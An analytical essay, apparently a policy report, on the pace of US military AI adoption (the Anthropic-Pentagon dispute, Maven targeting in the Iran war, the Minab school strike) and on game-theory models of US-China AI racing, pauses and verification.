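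Anthropic feared that its models could help with mass surveillance or run autonomous armed drones. It argued in court that the government was retaliating against it for refusing to allow unrestricted military use. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere if it disliked Anthropic's terms, and it did so when OpenAI agreed a deal within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic. The supply chain label went much further by also stopping military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

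Courts have so far split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that officials had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis to think it would sabotage its model (Fortune's *Judge* (2026)). Under her ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude (Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026)). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a different law by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk and had acted over a contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*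 (2026)).

The dispute has had mixed effects on the speed of deployment. Other suppliers have learned that insisting on limits to military use can lose them far more than one contract, so they are less likely to do it. But the government put control over its AI ahead of speed, and the Pentagon had to use time and staff to replace a leading model that was already part of its main targeting system.

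Government lawyers defended the label partly by arguing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware. If that is true, it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude and to every new model the department is supposed to deploy within 30 days.

### What outsiders can see of China's military AI

In NSPM-11, Trump justifies faster adoption by stating that America's competitors deploy military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The public text gives no evidence for this. China is the most important competitor, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish much less than the Pentagon about the AI they use.

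China's leaders want military AI. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government expected "intelligent" warfare to follow today's warfare, which centres on networks and data. Xi Jinping has since called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study, examined about 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. From these it estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence and software to predict when equipment would need repair. The study is old for this field and leaves out secret purchases.

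More recent evidence shows that the PLA can use the same kind of models as Chinese companies. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI and could carry out support tasks by itself. It also reported university researchers' claim that a DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Open models make such experiments cheap, and the PLA can use them without waiting for a company's permission, which the Pentagon had to do with Claude.

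An exhibition or a research claim does not show that soldiers use a system or that it works. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has had little chance to test its AI in combat. Hegseth's strategy counts two decades of American combat data as an advantage that no other military can copy. American planners may therefore be overestimating China, but they can't safely assume that. Chinese planners have much better evidence about the United States, which publishes its deadlines and has used AI openly in a large war. If rivalry makes each side copy the other, China may now have the stronger reason to hurry.

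### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir developed it into a system that combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapon, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this work, said Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024.

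The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 8 April, the White House had counted more than 13,000 American strikes in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

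Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) wrote that it "does not directly create targets" and helps identify points of interest. Both accounts could be partly right, because a point of interest can become a target once an officer approves it.

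### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182. The school had once been part of a military base. The UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). By early July, the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026).

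Nearly every account of the cause includes outdated intelligence that still showed the school as a military site. AI's role is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on human mistakes in wartime. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. Three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's own target-development software to check old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

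In September Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review that also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on Maven (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). It reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. All of this could be true, because a system can work as designed and still pass on an old error, recommending the wrong building to an officer who has learned to trust it.

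Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged assumptions. AI that copies existing routines can therefore make the same mistakes faster. Lewis added that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask suppliers for them.

More checking would probably not have taken much staff time. If an officer spent 30 minutes reviewing each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, or about 42 people working one 12-hour shift. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so staff could have done much of this beforehand. Careful review was possible even with software this fast, as long as someone assigned enough people to it.

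The Minab strike is weaker evidence that rivalry between AI powers shortens testing. Iran is not a leading AI power, and the Pentagon had been developing Maven for nearly nine years, so it did not rush the system into service. Hegseth's strategy was only seven weeks old at the time, and nobody has shown that it affected the strike. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, people were hasty in how they used the system.

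Central Command, which runs operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and started using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software that compares every target with recent satellite images could catch errors that a tired analyst would miss. But outsiders can't judge whether the changes address the real cause, because the investigators' findings are not public. Central Command received them in April, KEYT reported, and the Pentagon had still not published them as of 26 November.

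### The military case for speed

The case for deploying the newest models quickly is strongest in cyber defence. Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding flaws in software, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official whom Klare quotes, warned that China may be closer to an equivalent than many American policymakers hope. A rival can start searching military networks for flaws the day it has such a model. A 30-day rule makes good sense here because waiting six months for a full evaluation leaves networks exposed in the meantime, while the likely faults of a new defensive tool, such as false alarms and repairs that break something, are mostly reversible.

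In battle, delay can kill people. A commander who finds a missile launcher ten minutes sooner may save everyone its next missile would have hit. Slow, human decisions aren't necessarily careful. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, working without AI, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and killed 290 people. A fair test would compare an AI system with the officers it would replace, who are often tired and short of time. If AI makes fewer mistakes than they do, each month of extra testing leads to more deaths, including civilian ones.

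Armies also learn about AI systems by using them. Testers can't reproduce a war, and soldiers who first use a system in combat will make their beginners' mistakes there. Hegseth wants operators to try new systems early and report problems within days, which should reveal faults that laboratory tests would miss. This is a strong argument for quickly putting new models into exercises and office work, but it doesn't require using them on real targets before the results are known.

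Faster adoption may also help prevent a war. A government that doubts it could win quickly has less reason to attack, so visible American progress might deter China. But it might instead convince Chinese leaders to act before the gap widens, and no one knows which effect would be larger.

The Iran war shows that faster targeting has limits. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. In July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the US had mostly run out of listed targets in Iran, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Faster strikes may have saved American lives in the first weeks, but no public study has measured this. An army that can already strike faster than it can find worthwhile targets would gain less from more speed than from learning what is inside the buildings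 on its list.

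## Why rivals may deploy before a system is ready

Two governments can both rush an AI system into use even if each would prefer that neither did. Unlike the single planner in Jones's model, neither can switch off the other's AI. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, in which the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. A game lists the players, what each can do, and each player's *payoff* from every outcome, which is a number for how much the player values it. An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

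Supporters of racing often argue that if "we" don't build the most powerful AI, "they" will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The post disputes that AI fits this description. Formal models also differ on whether it does, mostly because they make different assumptions about what one state's restraint would achieve. Most of these models concern AGI or *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, so they apply much less to office chatbots.

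### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

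A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the team's hostility toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team cuts back on safety until the better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster if it wins.

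The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where skill also ranges from 0 to 1. The least skilled team could then tie with the most skilled and most careful team by taking no care.

| Teams | Hostility | Risk if teams know nobody's skill, even their own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
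| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak.

Hostility (*e*) in this model is relative to how bad the disaster would be. If the disaster becomes twice as bad compared with winning, *e* halves, and the teams take at least as much care as before. This fits the common intuition that a worse shared danger is a stronger deterrent.

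*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race in which states can wait to learn more, an option missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model. In this model, a state that is far behind has little reason to take risks, because it would probably lose anyway. The danger comes from a capable state that is somewhat behind and very hostile to the leader, since cutting corners gives it a real chance of winning. If such a state catches up through ordinary research, the shared risk falls.

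Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. Suppose a state can deploy a modest system with a 2% risk of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% risk, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then cut the powerful system's risk to 10%, and the state switches to it, so the risk it takes rises from 2% to 10%. Once the powerful system is safe enough that the state already uses it, further safety improvements only reduce the danger.

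### When both states can hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two countries. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The outcome is worth *A* to the country that gets AGI first and *B* to the other. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

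Countries that choose the same pace have an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. A country whose rival is cautious therefore gains by accelerating when

*(½ − x) × (A − B) > c*

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first country to build it and 20 to the second, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. If two equally matched countries are both cautious, each has a 50% chance of being first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance to 80%, which is worth 24 (30% of the 80-point difference between first and second). Let *c* be what a country loses by accelerating. If *c* is below 24, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is above 24, shared restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it.

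Mutual acceleration, however, remains stable at any *c*. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries face the danger anyway, and a country that holds back only makes itself less likely to be first. The danger can therefore keep two cautious countries from racing, but once both are racing, they would have to change course together to stop. Abraham and colleagues conclude that each would need a way to verify what the other is doing.

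In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. This threat can preserve restraint if AGI is probably many rounds away and both countries do better in the meantime under mutual caution than under mutual racing. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer because the countries have fewer future rounds of mutual caution to lose. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still seems distant, but governments may also see the least need for one then.

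### How a shared catastrophe can drop out of the choice

A catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all in a model by David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are ready to deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state, and *I* the leader's investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

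*leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower: −(1 − π)D*

The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both states. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and the state deploys as soon as *πV* is greater than *I*.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that leads, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected loss is 30 and the follower's is 100, so each state would rather lead. If each state would lose 5,000 in a catastrophe, the expected losses rise to 930 for the leader and 1,000 for the follower, so leading is still better by 70.

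Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values where states deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers, it runs from 12.5, where leading becomes better than following, to 137.5, where deployment becomes worth its risk to the leader. At a catastrophe cost of 5,000, the upper end rises to about 1,260. States are no more willing to deploy than before, but many more of their deployments carry an expected loss.

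Under nuclear deterrence, a state that doesn't attack can usually expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive attacking becomes. But in the model, a state that doesn't deploy AGI is still at risk, because its rival's system could cause the same disaster.

Confidence in its own safety work makes a state more eager to deploy first, though if each state thinks its AGI is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a state believes its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance. With *D* at 500, being first is worth an extra 50 to that state, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would want to deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

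For the same reason, Tan expects that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not stop a race. The accident would convince states that *D* is larger, but *D* cancels out. If each state thinks it is the safer developer, the accident would even raise the saviour premium and speed up the race.

### An example with three zones

One example can produce both of these conclusions, even though they look incompatible. Two equal states can each deploy a powerful AI early or wait for better evidence that it is safe. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100. If only one state deploys early, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 20% chance of happening and is worth −*D* to each side. If both wait, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and they share the prize, 50 each. If both deploy early, each is equally likely to win, so the gain and loss average to zero.

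Suppose first that the rival waits. A state then expects

*from deploying: 80% × 100 − 20% × D = 80 − 0.2D*

*from waiting: 95% × 50 − 5% × D = 47.5 − 0.05D*

Deploying is better only when *D* is below about 217, the point at which a catastrophe is a little more than twice as bad as losing. Restraint can be stable above that level, as in the RAND model.

If the rival deploys, a state that waits expects −80 − 0.2*D*. If it deploys too and this adds no risk, it expects −0.2*D*, which is better by 80 however large *D* is. This cancellation result would apply if both systems had the same flaw, so that both failed or neither did.

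If the second system instead adds its own independent 20% risk, the chance that at least one fails is 36%. A state that deploys then has an expected payoff of −0.36*D*, which is better than waiting only when *D* is below 500. The table shows one state's payoffs in this version.

| *D* | Both wait | Only this state deploys | Only the rival deploys | Both deploy | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
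| 100 | 42.5 | 60 | −100 | −36 | Both rush |
| 300 | 32.5 | 20 | −140 | −108 | Both wait or both rush |
| 600 | 17.5 | −40 | −200 | −216 | Both wait |

Abraham and colleagues consider whether a state should break mutual restraint. They find that danger can support restraint, because holding back keeps the risk at 5%. Tan finds that danger doesn't matter, because one of the two states is certain to deploy and holding back can't reduce the risk. The two models agree on what a state should do if its rival races. Waiting is never the only stable outcome in either model, because a second deployment adds no danger. The RAND report lists added danger from a second deployment as a possible extension.

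Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND game is set before the race begins and his own is set once it is under way. But two states already racing might each stop if the other did, in which case the danger still affects their choice. Timing matters less than what each state expects the other to do and whether its own system would add to the risk. In the example, a warning shot that convinced both states that *D* was 300 instead of 150 would make restraint possible but wouldn't guarantee it.

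When *D* is between 217 and 500, whether a state should wait depends on how much it trusts its rival to wait. At *D* = 300, a state that waits gains 12.5 if its rival also waits but loses 32 if the rival deploys, so it should wait only if it is at least 72% sure that the rival will. An agreement needs less trust when both sides fear a catastrophe more. At *D* = 400, a state needs to be only 37% sure.

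Katzke and Futerman (2024) place the race to superintelligence in this middle zone and call it a trust dilemma. They argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make racing extremely dangerous. For example, a rival that expects to lose everything might start a war. Their argument supports cooperation if leaders fear such dangers much more than defeat. Leaders who think defeat is almost as bad as extinction would set *D* close to 100 and rush.

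*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds three zones, in a more realistic game. Two companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the most capable AI gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is intermediate, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. If it is high, only keeping pace is stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies both favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

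The high-danger zone has a different cause in this game. Danger depends only on the most capable AI, so a second system adds none. But a leader that slows down can keep everyone safe until its rival catches up, and if the danger is great enough, that period of safety is worth losing some of its lead. A state far ahead may therefore have a reason to slow down alone that two equal states lack.

RAND also published Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which presents a set of games that include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Root finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. This fits the example, where waiting becomes the only stable outcome because a second system adds to the danger.

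### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that it would be good for the world but that each state would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a model in which states can pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a paused rival. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

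In a race between two equally capable states where losing is worth nothing, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if skill and speed largely decide the winner. According to the paper's formulas, both states then race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those limits, either outcome is stable. Pausing becomes much more attractive when the result is more uncertain, because racing then raises the chance of winning only to 68%, and the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

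A smaller prize for winning also helps. If the loser still gets benefits worth 0.3, for instance because it can later use the winner's technology, the limits in the closely decided race fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard sees the leader's pause as its only chance, so it races. In this range, a moratorium has to give the laggard a reason to pause, such as a share of the benefits.

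Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see *C* as higher. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the first international AI safety summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. The evidence about governments is weak, because a government can set up a safety institute and still think losing the race would be worse than an accident. They also cite Biden's order on AI, which Trump later cancelled.

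The researchers also assume the 15% risk, basing it loosely on surveys of AI experts. In their model a pause removes the danger completely, whereas in the earlier example waiting leaves a 5% risk. A less effective pause would be worth less, so a state would need to fear catastrophe more before choosing it.

### Impatience, shared danger and the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models competing AI companies and separates three reasons they might race faster than is good for them jointly. The companies are impatient for the benefits, each counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and moving faster gives each a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

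The model covers the period from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies racing at full speed get through this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule sets one pace for all three and maximises their joint payoff, impatience is their only remaining reason to hurry. The table shows the effect of removing each of the other pressures separately. The 37-month figure comes from applying the paper's formula for arrival dates.

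| What hurries the companies | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience only | 69 months | 6% |
| Impatience and ignoring others' share of the danger | 55 months | 12% |
| Impatience and the contest | 37 months | 33% |
| All three | 18 months | 75% |

Ignoring other companies' losses adds 6 percentage points of risk by itself, and the contest by itself adds 27. Together they add 69, because a company that ignores most of the danger responds much more strongly to the prize. The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule therefore depends on which pressure is removed first. It is 91% if the contest is removed first and 39% if the other pressure is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, these shares fall to 69% and 20%.

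The contest's importance also comes partly from how Gan sets up the calculation. Gan assumes that companies race at a certain speed, then makes the contest strong enough to produce that speed. The speed and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. The results are therefore more useful for understanding how the pressures combine than for estimating how large they are.

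In the model, one company can't slow the race much alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if every company follows the rule. If every company instead raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54%, partly because the companies then race faster, much like the states that switch to a more powerful system once it becomes safer. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow them down.

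Companies compete for customers, but states may fear losing much more. If they do, competition would be stronger between states than between companies. States also bear more of the danger from an unready system than a company's shareholders do, which should make them more careful.

### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowledge about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows nobody's skill, including its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a stronger reason to take risks. In the earlier table, two mildly hostile teams run no risk if they have no information, but a 42% risk if both teams' skill is known to both. That is still safer than each team knowing only its own skill, because a clear leader can see that it has time to be careful.

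Fudenberg and Koh find instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. They assume that a company deploys a new model some time after building it, and that its rival doesn't see the model until deployment. A company that breaks the shared pace can therefore gain a lead before its rival responds. Restraint survives any delay between building and deployment if the danger is high enough, and fails even with a short delay if the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

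The results differ because the players can use the information differently. The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of care once, so they can use a rival's skill only to judge how close the race is. Companies that can keep adjusting their speed can each agree to hold back as long as the other does, but only if they can detect cheating. Information about whether a rival is keeping an agreement therefore helps, but information about how close it is to winning can hurt. Inspectors may find it hard to provide one kind without the other.

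Tan expects verification to ease the pressure to deploy early at some times and increase it at others. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years from AGI, the leader can take more time over safety. If they find that the leader is about to deploy, the rival may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

In the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. Each must be able to detect a secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive. In the main example, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years the follower could catch up in less than six months. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and under these assumptions the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about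 19 months.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin. If both countries also did verified safety research during the pause, the agreement could last about 26 months. Pauses are harder to keep between more equal countries, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. As in the RAND model, mutual racing stays stable throughout, so even affordable monitoring doesn't ensure that the countries sign.

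### Making the winner pay or share

A catastrophe that both states bear equally cancels out, so Tan proposes a cost that falls only on the state or company that deploys. Before deployment, a developer would deposit money in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Someone has to collect the money before a disaster because nobody could collect it after an existential one.

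In the model, the right deposit is 2*D*. A developer already counts its own loss of *D* when it decides whether deployment is worth the risk, but a planner who cared about both states would count *D* twice. In the earlier example, where *D* is 500, the deposit would be 1,000, or ten times the value of the AGI. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and presents the rule as a guide for smaller disasters. A catastrophe would also hurt countries outside the race, so even 2*D* leaves out much of the harm.

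A much smaller deposit could still change the decision. Under the formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the AI proves unsafe, which has a 20% chance in this case, so the deposit would have to exceed 350 to make following better than leading. Under the practical proposal, a developer without a certificate is certain to lose the deposit, so anything over 70 would be enough. Because the penalty for skipping tests is certain, it can be much smaller than a penalty for disasters and still deter a rush.

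The bigger problem is enforcement, since a government can require a deposit from a company, but no court could make the United States or China pay one. A government in a race is more likely to be tempted to limit its companies' liability than to increase it.

The other remedy, which Tan suggests, is a "windfall clause", an agreement that gives the loser part of the winner's gains. With *D* at 500 in the same numerical case, the clause would have to give the loser about 48% to remove the suicide region. The necessary share rises with the danger but never exceeds half. In the example with three zones, guaranteeing each side 50 whenever the AI is safe would leave neither state with anything to gain from deploying early, whatever the value of *D*.

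A promise to share the benefits of winning matters most when the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it is also hardest to believe then, because nobody could force the winner to hand over half the benefits. Sharing the technology before anyone wins would be more credible. Gan finds that if every company immediately published all its discoveries, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. However, real companies publish late and keep some work private, and Gan's model leaves out the foreign rivals who would also read what they published.

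Rivals could also share through smaller deals. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends the cancellation model to any number of players and lets pairs of them make agreements that raise the value of both sides' AI. It assumes that such deals aren't currently worthwhile, partly because of transaction costs. That would explain why competitors with a common interest in safety rarely cooperate directly, and it suggests that an outside body would have to make cooperation worthwhile.

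### What the results depend on

The rush to deploy depends heavily on the assumption that there is a single winner. Suppose that in the example with three zones, a state that lost the race still missed the prize but suffered no further loss, instead of a loss of 100. Waiting would then be the best choice whatever the rival did once *D* passed about 217, instead of 500. Fear of defeat creates almost all of the middle zone, where states that would prefer to wait may rush because they don't trust each other. The RAND report adds that a country might even do better by coming second, if it could learn from the first country's efforts.

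The models also assume that each state is a single actor with one set of payoffs. In practice, leaders, ministries, armed forces and companies all shape the decision. As Roussel and colleagues note, an American president also competes for votes every four years, so a choice bad for the country can still be good for the person making it. An official who would be blamed for falling behind, but not for a disaster years later, may behave as if *D* were small. Divided governments can also be slower, since a legislature or court may block a rush the leader wants.

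The example also assumes that everyone knows the risks. Suppose one state believes that an early deployment has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the other believes it has a 20% chance. With *D* at 600, the more optimistic state deploys and the more worried one waits, whatever its rival does. If the true chance is 20%, the state that deploys has underestimated the danger. Research that gave both governments the same well-founded estimate could therefore prevent a rush without a treaty, provided the estimate was high enough.

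Most of the models have only two players, which makes restraint look easier than it would be with more. If a state thinks each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one deploys is 10% with one rival and 41% with five. According to Tan, the cancellation result would still hold in a larger race because every player would bear the same catastrophe.

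## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether racing serves them

Game-theory models of an AI race start with two players who both want to be first. That description fits some American companies well, the American government less well, and China's government least well.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a state as racing to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to get AGI before its rivals do. By this definition, heavy spending on AI doesn't prove that a state is racing, because its government may just want more productive factories. Talk of "the AI race" also mixes up three contests: to build the most capable AI, to spread AI through the economy, and to equip armed forces with it. A country can compete hard in one of these while putting little effort into another.

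### Building the most capable AI

American officials often talk as if they were racing. In 2024 the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, recommended a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. President Trump has since said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). American companies also spend as if they were racing. By March 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

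The government's own conduct is less consistent. Agencies have committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, less than 1% of what those four companies planned to spend in one year, and the money is for science, not for a bid to build AGI. The Energy Department announced its October awards as a way "to Advance Super Intelligence", but they too support scientific projects. The White House has also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China. The government would be unlikely to let its main rival buy the equipment to build AGI if it were convinced that the first country with AGI would dominate all others.

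Chinese official texts contain much less about AGI. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI. Some hawkish Americans agree. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025) describes China as competing to spread its technology cheaply rather than to build the best.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 points the other way, because it calls for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* notes that no major national policy document in China had explicitly mentioned AGI before. But the newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) points out that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI". A commenter on the forum thread *China declares AGI development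 to be a part of 5 year plan* adds that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose" AI is a better translation. The wording may therefore be less new than it looks, although a five-year plan carries more weight with officials than most documents. The call for "exploring" also sets no date or method. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

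Beijing's chip policy is better evidence of whether it is racing than the wording it uses. Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones, yet when Washington allowed the H200 sales, Beijing restricted imports to favour China's own chip industry. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably have bought every chip on offer. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to make China self-reliant in technology, so Beijing may be preparing to compete later on its own hardware.

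Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about AGI. Chinese developers are also trying to catch up with American work on AI that improves itself (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). By November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better and better AI, could threaten human survival. Some readers think the article expresses the journal's own view, not a change of policy. If party leaders share that view, they consider very powerful AI possible, which could make them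 more cautious or more eager to build it.

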